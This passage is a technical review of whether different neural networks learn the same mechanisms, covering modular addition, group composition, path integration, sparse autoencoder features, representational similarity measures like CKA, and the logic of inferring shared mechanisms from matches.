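cos(θₐ + φ) + cos(θ_b + ψ), where θₐ = 2πfa/n and θ_b = 2πfb/n

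Here f is the unit's frequency, and φ and ψ are its phases, which set where the two waves peak. If the phases are equal, the expression becomes

(cos θₐ + cos θ_b) cos φ − (sin θₐ + sin θ_b) sin φ

Every unit at that frequency then mixes the same two quantities, the coordinates of the sum of two points on a circle, so the group's joint activity fills a disc, as in the pizza algorithm. If the phases are independent, the units mix four quantities and their joint activity lies on a torus. The first layer cannot contain the clock's representation in either case, because cos(θₐ + θ_b) cannot be written as a wave in a plus a wave in b.

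The researchers tested this with n = 59. Besides the two kinds of transformer, they trained simpler networks that either added the embeddings or concatenated them (placed them side by side). They grouped each network's units by frequency and used principal component analysis to see how many dimensions each group's activity filled. Two components explained more than 99% of the variance in examples of the adding network and of both transformers, which were the clock and pizza networks that Zhong's team had released. In the concatenating network, four components each explained about 25% of the variance, as expected for a torus.

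They also recorded which pair of numbers activated each unit most strongly, since a unit with equal phases should peak where a and b are equal or nearly equal. The results section gives 703 as the total number of networks tested across the four designs, but the appendix gives 703 for each design, which would make 2,812. The peaks had similar distributions in the two transformer designs, with a distance of about 0.03 on a scale where zero means identical. The distance between the fixed-attention transformers and the concatenating networks was about 0.20.

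Finally, they trained 100 seeds of each model with one, two or three layers and counted the holes in each group's activity. A disc has no holes, a circle has one loop, and a torus has two independent loops and an enclosed space. The two transformers and the adding network mostly had discs in the first layer and discs or circles in later layers. The concatenating network changed from a torus to a circle across layers.

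This is good evidence that the two types of attention produce similar first-layer activity, but weaker evidence that they use one algorithm, because gradient symmetry still separates them. The distance between their gradient-symmetry distributions was 0.78, compared with 0.21 for distance irrelevance. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues call both distances small in the text, but their table labels 0.78 a very strong difference. Neither measure separates every pair of networks, so the two original categories are less distinct than their names suggest.

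The claim that all four designs share a geometry also depends on a loose definition of sharing. Unlike a torus, a disc has no holes, but the researchers put the two in one class because a disc is a linear projection of the torus. A single wave in *a* is also a linear projection of the torus, even though it carries no information about *b*. A useful definition would have to specify which projections are allowed.

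The study doesn't explain the networks without circular embeddings, which were the majority in Zhong's experiment, and it doesn't cover intermediate strengths of attention. A few units in the ordinary transformers also had a component that depended on a + b, as in the clock, so the equation for first-layer units is only approximate in those transformers.

### Combining shuffles

Modular addition belongs to a larger family of tasks called group composition. A group is a set of reversible operations in which doing any two in a row has the same effect as a single operation in the set. For example, the 120 ways to shuffle five cards form the group S₅. A network trained on this group receives two shuffles and must output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one and then the other. Unlike in addition, the order of the two inputs matters.

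*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed that networks solve these tasks with representations in the mathematical sense. A representation ρ assigns each operation a matrix, so that multiplying two operations' matrices gives the matrix for the combined operation. In the proposed algorithm, the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them to get ρ(ab), and scores each answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹). The trace is largest when c = ab. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2 cos(w(a + b − c)), which is the clock's logit up to a factor of two.

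A group has a limited set of irreducible representations, from which all its other representations can be built. For modular addition, these correspond to the frequencies. Chughtai and colleagues trained two architectures on seven groups, with four seeds each, and concluded that every network used their algorithm. But when they trained 50 seeds on S₅, the networks differed in which representations they learned and how many. Most often a network learned two, usually the sign representation, which records only whether a shuffle is odd or even, and the four-dimensional standard representation, and no network learned the six-dimensional one.

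The researchers concluded that their results supported weak universality, since the networks shared a family of circuits, but not strong universality.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues trained 128 networks of the same kind on S₅ and 100 on shuffles of six cards, but described a different algorithm. In their account, most units test whether the combined shuffle belongs to a particular coset, such as the set of all shuffles that move card 1 to place 5.

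If the first shuffle moves card 1 to place m, the combined shuffle moves it to place 5 only if the second shuffle moves the card at m to place 5. A unit can check this by assigning the five places the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. It adds the value of the place where the first shuffle puts card 1 and subtracts the value of the place from which the second shuffle takes the card for place 5. The result is zero only if the two places match. Checks for other cards and places then identify the whole shuffle.

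The activity of over 99% of the units depended on cosets in this way. Except for the sign representation, Stander and colleagues found no evidence that the networks multiplied matrices. To test their account, they reversed the sign of one shuffle's contribution, which reduced accuracy to 0%. Reversing the signs of both contributions left accuracy at 100%, as expected if the network relies on contributions cancelling.

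Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, showed that both teams had described real properties of the same units. In all the networks they examined, each unit's activity came from one irreducible representation and was nearly constant on cosets. This is because the representation's matrices rearrange a small set of vectors. The standard representation of S₅ has five such vectors, evenly spaced in four dimensions, and a shuffle rearranges them the same way it rearranges the cards. A unit that tracks one vector responds the same way to all shuffles that send that vector to the same place.

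They tested this account by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for each network. A program built an idealised copy of the network from the account, calculated how far the real network could differ from the copy, and derived the minimum from that. For 45 of 100 networks trained on S₅, the guaranteed accuracy was at least 95%. For roughly half it was zero, and they found that many of these networks did depart from the proposed circuit. The coset account by itself gave a guarantee of zero for every network, though they caution that a poor guarantee is not strong evidence against an explanation.

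They also repeated Stander's interventions on a network that could not be using the coset algorithm, and the results went in the same direction. The interventions therefore gave the coset account only weak support, although different results could have refuted it.

It is now settled that these units have both properties and that the representations networks learn vary between seeds, but it is still unclear how roughly half of the S₅ networks combine their units into a complete calculation. The variation between seeds is less arbitrary than it first seemed, because Wu and colleagues found that networks more often learn representations with smaller sets of vectors. For example, a complete circuit needs at least 25 units for the standard representation but at least 100 for another representation of the same dimension, which networks learn less often.

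### Path integration as group composition

Path integration fits the same framework if each step of a walk is treated as one operation. In the ring mechanism proposed for band units, each ring performs a continuous form of modular addition at every step.

Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, analysed networks that combine k operations instead of two. They proved that a network with two layers of weights, initialised very small, learns one irreducible representation at a time. The order depends on how strongly each is present in the encoding of the operations, which the experimenter chooses. This type of network needs on the order of 2ᵏ units, or about a million for the 20-step walks of the standard experiment. A recurrent network can avoid needing so many by combining the operations one by one.

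This may explain why the frequencies in modular addition vary between seeds. If each number has its own input line, with no other structure, the encoding contains every frequency in equal amounts. The theory then gives no reason for the network to learn one frequency over another, so random differences in the starting weights could determine which ones it learns. An encoding with unequal amounts would favour the same frequencies in every run.

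Kunin, Kymn and colleagues (2026), in *A group theoretic perspective on path integration*, extended the proof to recurrent networks. For shifts in two dimensions, the irreducible representations are plane waves, which also make up a hexagonal lattice. In their simulations, units abruptly specialised in individual representations and formed groups with evenly spread phases. This improves on an older theory that derives grid cells from the animal's probabilities of moving between places. Dorrell and Whittington point out that each module in that theory has only two neurons.

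Kunin and colleagues call their groups "modules", but a group tuned to a single plane wave would have striped maps, so the groups seem closer to band units than to modules of grid cells. As in the earlier analysis of readout targets, the waves that contribute most to the target come first, so the choice of waves depends on the experimenter's encoding. The new theory adds an account of how a recurrent network acquires these waves.

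### How many solutions recurrent networks find

No such complete theory exists for most recurrent networks, so researchers train many and compare them. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports that networks with identical hyperparameters reached qualitatively different solutions on several tasks. The solutions fell into a few types, which the researchers could partly predict from activity during ordinary trials. Testing the networks outside their training conditions helped reveal the differences.

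The differences may also affect only part of a mechanism. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026), networks trained on the same task with the same loss developed several internal structures, but the population of units producing the slow theta rhythm stayed relatively independent of the others in most runs. Examining only one network would not have shown which features recur.

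*Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (Huang, Singh and colleagues, 2024) is the largest of these comparisons. It studied 3,400 networks trained on four tasks and measured how much they differed in their weights, in how their activity changes over time, and in their errors on unfamiliar inputs. As the Kempner Institute explains, the weight comparison ignored the numbering of the units, because renumbering them doesn't change what a network does.

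*Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (2026) argues that the first two measures show only how widely solutions are spread. The third also tests whether networks that perform equally well in training still behave alike under conditions they were not optimised for.

Agreement between seeds can also come from training's bias toward simple solutions. In *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025), researchers trained networks one after another and penalised each one if a weighted sum of its activity could predict the activity of earlier networks, or the reverse. The new networks held information in patterns of activity that changed over time, instead of the usual stable patterns. Some of them also did better than the usual solutions in difficult conditions outside training. Ordinary training had therefore narrowed the range of solutions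 more than these tasks required.

The same experiment could be run on path integration. If networks penalised for resembling the usual ones still developed band units, that would be much stronger evidence that the task favours such units than finding them in another hundred networks trained from new seeds without the penalty.

### Fixing the level of description

Different definitions of "the same mechanism" give different verdicts on the same modular-addition networks:

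| Two networks count as the same if | Fixed and ordinary attention | Attention and concatenation |
|---|---|---|
| They give the right answers | Same | Same |
| Their first-layer activity at each frequency has the same number of dimensions | Same | Different |
| Their first-layer activity is a torus or a linear projection of one | Same | Same |
| Their distributions of gradient symmetry are close | Different | Different |

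Which of these definitions to use depends on the purpose. Predicting which sums will fail when noise is added requires knowing how the logits depend on a − b, while reusing a list of important units from one network in another requires both networks to have the same units or clear counterparts.

Researchers can fix the level of comparison before training by writing down what they want to carry over from one network to another. They then decide which differences to ignore, such as the numbering of units or the choice of frequencies, and set a measure of similarity and a threshold. They should also test the measure on two networks built to use different mechanisms. If those two networks count as the same, the measure is too loose to support a claim that trained networks share a mechanism.

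## Comparisons across language and vision models

Researchers have worked out the whole calculation of some networks that do modular addition, but not of any large language model. Comparisons of larger models therefore rely on statistical measures of similarity, and the results depend heavily on what is compared. In retrained copies of one small language model, only about one unit in twenty has a close counterpart in another copy. But a single rotation lines up much of the internal geometry of language models from different developers.

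### Neurons in retrained copies of GPT-2

In 2024, Gurnee and colleagues compared five copies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, each trained from a different random seed. They found that 1–5% of units were "universal neurons", meaning that they were active on the same text as some unit in another copy.

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, applied the same method to five copies of the smallest GPT-2 at three points in training. For each unit in a reference copy, they found the unit in another copy whose activity correlated best with it over five million tokens (words or pieces of words). They then repeated the search after replacing the other copy's units with random mixtures of those units. They counted a unit as universal if its best correlation with a real unit exceeded its best correlation with a mixture by more than 0.5.

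The random mixtures are a null model. They contain the same information as the original units, so a unit that matches the mixtures as well as it matches the original units has no particular counterpart in the other copy. If a unit passes the test, a single unit in the other copy has the same pattern of activity.

By this rule, 4.7% of units were universal after 100,000 training steps and 5.7% after 300,000. The threshold affected the percentage more than the extra training did. At the last checkpoint, a threshold of 0.4 gave 11.3% and a threshold of 0.6 gave 2.4%. More than 80% of universal units were still universal at the next checkpoint, and more than 90% were in two of the last layers.

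Nandan and colleagues also silenced units by setting their output to zero. Silencing the universal units changed the model's predictions substantially, especially in the first layer, whereas silencing all the others reportedly changed them very little. The second result is hard to take literally, because this GPT-2 has 36,864 such units and silencing all but the universal ones would leave only about 2,100. If they actually silenced a smaller control group, the same caution about matched controls applies as in the grid-cell ablations.

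### Features that change with the seed

The copies could have learned the same things even if few of their units are universal, because one unit often responds to several unrelated properties of the text, and one property can be spread over many units. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to separate these properties. Each SAE feature has an encoder direction, which detects the feature in the model's activity, and a decoder direction, which the SAE adds when it reconstructs that activity.

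Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same model with the same data in the same order, changing only the SAE's seed. They paired each feature in one SAE with a different feature in the other so that the average similarity was as high as possible. They did this separately for the encoder and decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.)

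Two SAEs with about 32,000 features each, trained on one layer of the small model Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their features. SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of a typical SAE's features still had no match in any of the other eight.

Some of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its nearest partner in the other SAE responded to fragments inside longer words. Anyone who trained only the second SAE would probably have missed the citation feature.

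The overlap also fell when the SAEs had more features or allowed more of them to be active at once, and it rose with longer training. SAEs that penalise total activity overlapped more than the newer TopK type, which keeps a fixed number of the most active features. These differences partly explain why earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller SAEs of the older type, had reported more than 90% overlap.

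SAEs can also agree because they share a seed. Another team had matched features between neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models using a public collection of SAEs. Paulo and Belrose learned from the developers that every SAE in the collection had started from the same seed, which probably made the features easier to match.

### How features can differ within a shared space

Lan and colleagues found much more agreement in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models*. They paired SAE features from different language models by how closely their activity correlated, then compared the overall geometry of the two sets and found significant similarity. This is compatible with the results of Paulo and Belrose, because two SAEs can cover the same space with different features.

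Suppose part of a model's activity varies freely within a plane. An SAE can reconstruct any point in the plane from three features whose directions are 120° apart, using only positive amounts of each. A second SAE can do this equally well with the same three directions rotated by 60°. Each feature in the first SAE has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with its nearest counterparts in the second. Under the 0.7 rule, the two SAEs share no features, although they describe the same plane.

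Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found evidence that this happens. For each feature, they estimated the probability that a similar one would reappear in an independently trained SAE. Stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the model's activity and preserve its predictions. Unstable features had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface forms in the text. In artificial data with known features, SAEs recovered the space that a group of features occupied but divided it differently with each seed.

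Researchers can remove a whole subspace from a model even if its features are unstable. But to monitor one labelled feature, they need to know that this feature would reappear, and not just the space around it.

### Autoencoders on random transformers

The text can also produce interpretable features when the model is untrained. Heap and colleagues tested this in 2025 by training SAEs on transformers with random weights. They scored each feature by having a language model describe what activates it and then use that description to predict where else the feature would be active. Features from random and trained transformers received similar scores.

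Even in a transformer with random weights, each word has its own input vector, and much of that vector is preserved through the layers. An SAE can therefore find a direction for a common word, or for a group of words that often occur together, even though the model has learned nothing about them.

Finding an interpretable feature is therefore weak evidence that training created it. Two models given the same text could also have matching features just because of the text's structure. If features match more often between trained models than between random ones, that structure cannot be the whole explanation.

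### Comparing whole layers

Researchers can also compare layers without identifying any features, by asking whether two models arrange the same inputs in the same way. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, used a measure called mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. For each input i, it lists the k inputs whose activity is closest to that of i in model A, makes the same list for model B, and counts the inputs on both lists:

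overlap = average over i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

The measure can also compare a vision model with a language model if each image has a caption. For each image-caption pair, it takes the k nearest images in the vision model's representations and the k nearest captions in the language model's. The score is the average fraction of those images whose own captions are among the k nearest captions. With 1,024 pairs and k = 10, two unrelated models would score about 0.01.

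Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more tasks had representations more similar to one another. Language models that were better at predicting text also had representations more similar to those of vision models, even when neither had been trained on the other's type of data. They proposed that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they called the Platonic representation, after Plato's idea that the things we see are shadows of an ideal reality.

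Huh and colleagues attributed convergence partly to constraints: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so models trained to do more have fewer options. Larger models are also more likely to be able to represent the best solution, if there is one. Huh and colleagues acknowledged that images and text contain different information, which may prevent full convergence.

### Correcting the scores for chance

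The second common measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA). It makes a table for each model showing how similar its activity is for every pair of inputs, centres both tables, and compares them:

CKA = ⟨K_A, K_B⟩ / (‖K_A‖ ‖K_B‖)

The numerator of CKA multiplies matching entries in the two tables and adds the results. CKA is 1 if the tables are proportional. Rotating a model's activity doesn't change its table, so it doesn't affect the score.

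*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger models can get higher similarity scores by chance, because they are wider and have more layers. If two models have d units each and their activity on n inputs is independent random noise, their CKA score is roughly d/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.5 for models with 1,024 units and 0.8 for models with 4,096. The effect is usually smaller with real activity, which varies less evenly across units. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score, which gives deeper models more chances to score high.

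Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling which input in one model goes with which input in the other. This preserves each model's own geometry but removes any real correspondence. They repeated the whole analysis on shuffled data, including the search for the best layers, and set a threshold τ that unrelated models would rarely exceed. The corrected score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ

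where s is the original score. A CKA of 0.85 with a threshold of 0.80 becomes 0.25.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are near one another, but not on the distances between them.

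A score above this threshold rules out a match due only to the models' size or the number of layers searched. It doesn't show that training produced the match, because random networks that preserve similarities in the input could also score above it.

### Fine and coarse agreement

Two months later, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, also questioned the nearest-neighbour result. In a collection of 1,024 images, a car's nearest neighbour may be any other vehicle, because nothing closer is available. With millions of images, its nearest neighbour can be a car in the same pose for a vision model, but a caption about the same make of car for a language model.

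For one vision model and one language model, the overlap with k = 10 was 0.135 on the original 1,024 pairs, meaning that their lists of ten nearest neighbours shared 1.35 entries on average. With 15 million pairs to search, the overlap fell to 0.008, or fewer than one shared neighbour in a hundred. The overlap between models trained on the same type of data remained stable. Koepke and colleagues also found that the link between a language model's ability and its agreement with vision models levelled off in recent models.

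The score didn't fall as the collection grew if k stayed at 1% of the collection's size. Koepke and colleagues concluded that language and vision models share broad categories but organise the details differently.

Shi, Han and colleagues argued in *From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026) that these studies disagree partly because some test for stronger agreement than others. For example, if the distances between items differ across two models but keep the same order, every item has the same nearest neighbours in both, but CKA can fall. Searching a larger collection with a fixed k also makes the nearest-neighbour test stricter, so some of the drop that Koepke's team found comes from the size of the collection.

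Models trained on the same type of data stayed in agreement under the same stricter test, so the drop in agreement between vision and language models shows that they differ in fine details.

Shi and colleagues have a stronger objection to the correction for CKA, which is that wide layers unrelated to a match can hide that match. Suppose two models agree at one pair of layers, with a score of 0.50 against a chance level of 0.10. Corrected on its own, this pair would score 0.44. But if another pair, of wide layers, has a chance level of 0.45, the best score on shuffled data will usually be about 0.45, and the corrected maximum will be only 0.09.

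In the LLaMA-1 family, the correction changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues instead compared fixed layers, in the middle or at the end of the language model, the correction did not change the direction of the trend. It is therefore still unclear whether models converge in their overall geometry.

They also examined a study that reported global agreement using minimum spanning trees, the shortest sets of links that connect all the inputs. About 88% of the links that two models' trees shared joined an input to its nearest neighbour, so the tree measure mostly repeated the local measure.

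All these scores depend on the inputs as well as the models. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) makes this point about the original hypothesis: a representation combines a trained model with the data used to test it. Two models may agree on photographs of common objects and disagree on medical scans, so a score on one dataset can't describe the models in general.

### Features that match after a rotation

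Directions in two models can look unrelated just because the models use different coordinates. Barez and colleagues explain that this is more of a problem in a transformer's residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to, than in its feed-forward layers. The feed-forward layers apply a nonlinear function to each unit separately, so individual units are meaningful. The residual stream has no such function to single out its axes. Two models could therefore have matching units in their feed-forward layers but use differently rotated coordinates in the residual stream.

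In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) tested whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on one copy of a model works on another. He used a transformer with 104,000 weights and nine copies of Pythia-70m trained from different seeds. When he applied an SAE trained on one copy to the residual stream of another, the reconstruction was usually worse than predicting the average activity. He then used one batch of text to find the rotation that best aligned the two copies. After the rotation, the same SAE explained 85–99% of the variance in the Pythia copies. The rotations were statistically indistinguishable from random ones.

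The recovery is less impressive compared with McCann's own null model. In the small transformer, the SAE explained 98–99% of the variance in the rotated activity, but it also explained 94–98% of the variance in random noise with the same averages and covariance as real activity. Most of the improvement could therefore come from aligning the directions in which activity varies most, even if individual features don't correspond.

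Comparing when each feature is active is more informative. Across the Pythia copies, the average correlation between a feature's activity in one copy and in another was at most 0.08 before the rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 after it. The rotation thus reveals some correspondence between features, but much of their activity still differs.

One of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with random rotations. SAEs trained separately on different copies had decoder directions that matched closely without any rotation, with an average best cosine of 0.91–0.93. In 512 dimensions, a random direction's best match among 4,096 others should have a cosine of only about 0.16. A shared starting seed for the SAEs, as in the Gemma 2 collection, could explain the close match, but this would need testing. McCann regards the decoder match as misleading evidence of shared features.

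### Rotations between language and vision models

McCann's largest model has about 70 million weights. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, tested rotations in much larger models, including 23 language models from five families with up to 32 billion weights. For each word, they computed the direction in a layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word, averaged over many contexts. They then tested whether the angles between different words' directions are the same in two models.

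In late layers, the average CKA between models from different families was 0.78. Two null models help to interpret this number:

| Comparison | Average CKA |
|---|---|
| Trained models, late layers | 0.78 |
| Random layers, trained output weights | 0.57 |
| Trained models, word labels shuffled | 0.002 |

Shuffling the labels rules out a match that would appear for any two sets of directions. Random layers show how much of the agreement comes from the output weights, which assign each word a direction before the other layers have any effect. These weights account for most of the score, and the trained layers add 0.21. Murphy and Brostow also removed what they could predict from how often words occur together, and the agreement fell only to 0.72.

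To test whether the directions work in another model, the researchers used 6,000 words to find the best rotation between the two models, then applied it to the directions for 300 other words. Adding a rotated direction to the second model changed the probabilities of other words in much the same pattern as adding that model's own direction. In middle layers, the correlation between the two patterns was 0.78, compared with 0.85 for the best linear map, which can also stretch and skew the space.

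The method also worked between types of model. Murphy and Brostow took the difference between the directions for "elephant" and "dog" in a Llama model trained only on text. They rotated it into a model that answers questions about images and added it to one half of a picture of two dogs. The second model then reported an elephant in that half. Across many such tests with different objects and four language models, the change succeeded 92% of the time.

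The image model in that test had learned from images paired with text, so Murphy and Brostow also used 19 image classifiers that had never received text as input. Transfer worked in both directions for all 437 pairs of classifiers and language models, but the effect was 20–23% as large as that of the receiving model's own direction. About two-thirds of the effect on a classifier also appeared in closely related categories, such as other types of dog. Vision models trained without labels showed no more agreement than networks with random layers.

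The transformer's design partly explains why a rotation is enough. Transformers rescale their activity to a standard length before each layer processes it. Changing the next layer's weights can undo a rotation but generally not a stretch, so the angles inside each model are meaningful. This doesn't explain why two models have similar angles. Murphy and Brostow suggest that both learn the same relations between things in the world, as the Platonic hypothesis proposes, but they leave testing this to future work.

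### Induction heads and other circuits

Two models with matching directions may still compute with them differently. The induction head is the best-known circuit that recurs across language models. If a text contains "Mrs Dalloway" and later "Mrs", an induction head attends to the word that followed the earlier "Mrs" and makes "Dalloway" more likely. The standard form uses two attention heads in different layers. The first gives each word information about the word before it. The second uses this information to find where the current word appeared earlier and copies what came next.

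Researchers can detect induction heads by giving a model a random sequence of tokens twice. The sequence has no familiar word pairs, so the model can predict the second half only by copying from the first. Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2022 that induction heads formed in transformers with two or more layers, including models with billions of weights. Their causal evidence came mainly from small models. For the largest ones, they relied on correlations, such as the heads forming at the same point in training when the model suddenly got better at using earlier text.

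Comparing models with different architectures is a more demanding test. In *Towards Universality* (2024), Junxuan Wang and colleagues studied Mamba, a language model that carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention heads. They found that most SAE features were similar in Mamba and a transformer, and that Mamba had a circuit analogous to the induction circuit, though it stored information about each token one position later. This supports weak universality, since the two models share a copying procedure but implement it with different parts.

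Networks with the same design can differ in how much they rely on each part. McCann trained five copies of his small transformer to check whether brackets were correctly paired, using the same fixed input and output weights in each. Their outputs were nearly identical. He then used one copy to predict how much damage the others would suffer if each of ten components were removed. The correlation between predicted and actual damage was only 0.52–0.69, even after he aligned the copies as well as he could.

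### Separating task, language and model

Wilam (2026) argues in *What, Where, and How* that a single question about universality combines several questions. He compared two code-writing models of about seven billion weights each, Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder, in Python and Rust. This let him see which results changed with the model and which changed with the programming language.

For each programming construct, such as a *for* loop, Wilam wrote many prompts and recorded which units were active in all of them. He then excluded the units that were also active when the word "for" appeared elsewhere, such as in a comment. He used the share of units left to measure how much of the activity was specific to the construct.

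Constructs ranked similarly in the two models by their number of specific units, with rank correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. The location of those units differed, with the clearest signal around layers 17–19 in Qwen and layers 6–7 in DeepSeek for both languages. The number of units also grew differently from layer to layer in the two models. In both models, the proportion of units that were specific was two to three times as high for Rust constructs as for Python constructs.

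Wilam concludes that what models represent is universal, but where and how they represent it is not. If so, an auditor could reuse a list of concepts from one model on another, but would have to locate the concepts again. The study compares only two models, however, so it can't show whether the difference comes from their architecture, training data or seeds.

Wilam's "circuits" are sets of active units, and he didn't trace the connections between them. He counted a unit as active if its output exceeded a fixed value, which was the same for both models. If activity grows across layers at different rates in the two models, this threshold will select more units at different depths in each, which could explain part of the difference in location.

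### Shared data and shared design

The copies of GPT-2 were trained from different seeds but share an architecture and training data, as do the copies of Pythia. Agreement among copies of either model therefore shows only that a result doesn't depend on the seed. The same is true of DeepMind's retrained grid-cell networks.

Comparing models from different developers is a stronger test of universality, but not as strong as the number of models suggests. Murphy and Brostow's 207 pairs come from 23 language models in five families. All 23 models are transformers trained to predict the next token, mostly on public text that overlaps between developers. A feature that appears in all of them could reflect the world the text describes, habits of writing, or the transformer's design.

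Murphy and Brostow ruled out one simple effect of shared text by removing statistics about which words occur together. This left longer patterns, such as the usual order of events in a story or the layout of an encyclopedia article. A model trained on separate text, in another language and about different subjects, would better test how much the agreement depends on shared data.

Human language shapes the training of image classifiers even though they receive no text, so they are less independent than they seem. Their labels come from ImageNet, whose categories follow WordNet, a database of English words. A classifier that must separate "beagle" from "wardrobe" learns distinctions that English speakers chose. This may be why the classifiers shared some geometry with language models in Murphy and Brostow's tests, while vision models trained without labels did not.

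## What evidence a claim of universality needs

If a trained network matches the brain or another network, that alone doesn't show why they match. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that several training objectives can share a best solution, so we can't tell from a network's grid cells which objective the brain optimises. They also note that an objective can have more than one good solution, so even a network trained on the brain's objective may arrive at a different solution from the brain's.

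In path integration, training with centre-surround targets and training with distance-preserving losses lead to the same hexagonal maps. However, thousands of networks in the 2022 sweep tracked position accurately without forming these maps.

The gap is wider for single units than for whole populations. Schaeffer and colleagues give the example of finding ripe apples in colour photographs. Any system that can do this needs some internal quantity that picks out round red objects, so researchers can predict that a brain and a network will both have one. But a system can spread that quantity over thousands of units in countless ways. Energy use, the number of neurons and the needs of other brain areas influence how the brain does it, while a network's solution depends on its loss and the course of its training. Schaeffer and colleagues expect individual units to match only if the task's demands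 overwhelm these other influences.

### Inferring a mechanism from a match

Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, use formal logic to lay out how neuroscientists often argue from correlations between model and brain activity. The argument depends on the premise that if a model's activity correlates with the brain's, the model does what the brain does. They doubt that anyone would defend this premise if asked. The defensible premise is the converse, that if a model does what the brain does, its activity will correlate with the brain's. Under that premise, concluding from a correlation that the model works like the brain is the fallacy of affirming the consequent.

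Different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, which philosophers call multiple realizability. For example, a clockwork clock and a digital one can look identical from outside. The hands of each perfectly predict the hands of the other, but you can't learn anything about the inside of one by opening the other.

Guest and Martin also found that researchers apply the first rule selectively. Some image classifiers mislabel pictures after changes too small for people to notice. Under the first rule, a model that fails to do what people do should not correlate with human data. But researchers usually conclude that the network needs better training. If they count matches in a model's favour and excuse mismatches, the comparison can't test the model.

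A match can still make a shared mechanism more likely without proving it. How much more likely depends on how often other mechanisms would produce the same match. Suppose a researcher initially gives a shared mechanism a 20% chance, and a shared mechanism would produce the match 90% of the time. If other mechanisms would produce it 60% of the time, the match raises the chance only to 27%. If they would produce it 5% of the time, the chance rises to 82%. Guest and Martin require that probabilistic arguments also reason from mechanism to data, as this one does.

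For example, neuroscientists have explained the hexagonal pattern of grid cells both with attractor networks and with models in which the pattern comes from interference between brain rhythms. A hexagonal map was likely under both, so observing one couldn't show which was right. Dorrell and Whittington point out that the interference models cannot explain conjunctive cells, which attractor networks need. Later attractor models also reproduced the rhythmic effects that had motivated the interference models.

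### The argument from hard tasks

Researchers often address the logical gap by arguing that hard tasks have few solutions. Cao and Yamins call this the contravariance principle. Many networks can tell a square from a circle on a plain background, but far fewer can sort photographs into a thousand categories. Two networks that succeed at the harder task are therefore more likely to resemble each other, and a brain that succeeds at it may resemble them too.

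Harder tasks plausibly make networks more alike by leaving fewer solutions, but having fewer solutions doesn't guarantee that they are more similar. If a harder task eliminates the solutions between two extremes, the average difference among the remaining ones increases.

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, turned the principle into theorems about networks with ReLU or a smooth version of it. They call two layers weakly aligned if a linear map, plus a constant, turns one network's activity into the other's. Layers are strongly aligned if individual units match, apart from scale. Their first theorem covers two networks that are exactly weakly aligned at two successive layers. In the earlier layer,

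share of units with a match ≥ m / d

where d is the number of units in the layer and m is the smallest number whose nonlinearity the task forces the layer to use. The proof for ReLU relies on the kink in each unit's response, where its input crosses zero. A linear map can rotate or stretch activity but can't remove a kink, so the kinks in the two networks have to line up. Each kink belongs to a particular unit.

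The guarantee is strong only for networks with little spare capacity. If path integration required 100 units (an invented number), the theorem would guarantee matches for 78% of the units in a layer of 128, but only 2.4% in a layer of 4,096.

A second theorem concerns minimal networks, which have no redundant units. If two of them are weakly aligned at the last layer, their units also match in earlier layers, apart from rare exceptions. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between brains and networks is "probably inevitable" for minimal solutions to hard tasks. They leave two assumptions for future work: that real networks and brains are minimal, and that learning doesn't steer networks towards the exceptions.

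The first assumption is doubtful for the grid-cell networks. Cueva and Wei's network tracked position with 100 recurrent units, whereas the standard experiment uses 4,096. The theorem also requires the two networks to match at the last layer. Networks trained on the same readout target do so by design. A network trained on coordinates and one trained on centre-surround bumps do not, because no linear map turns coordinates into bumps, so the theorem gives no reason to expect the same units in both.

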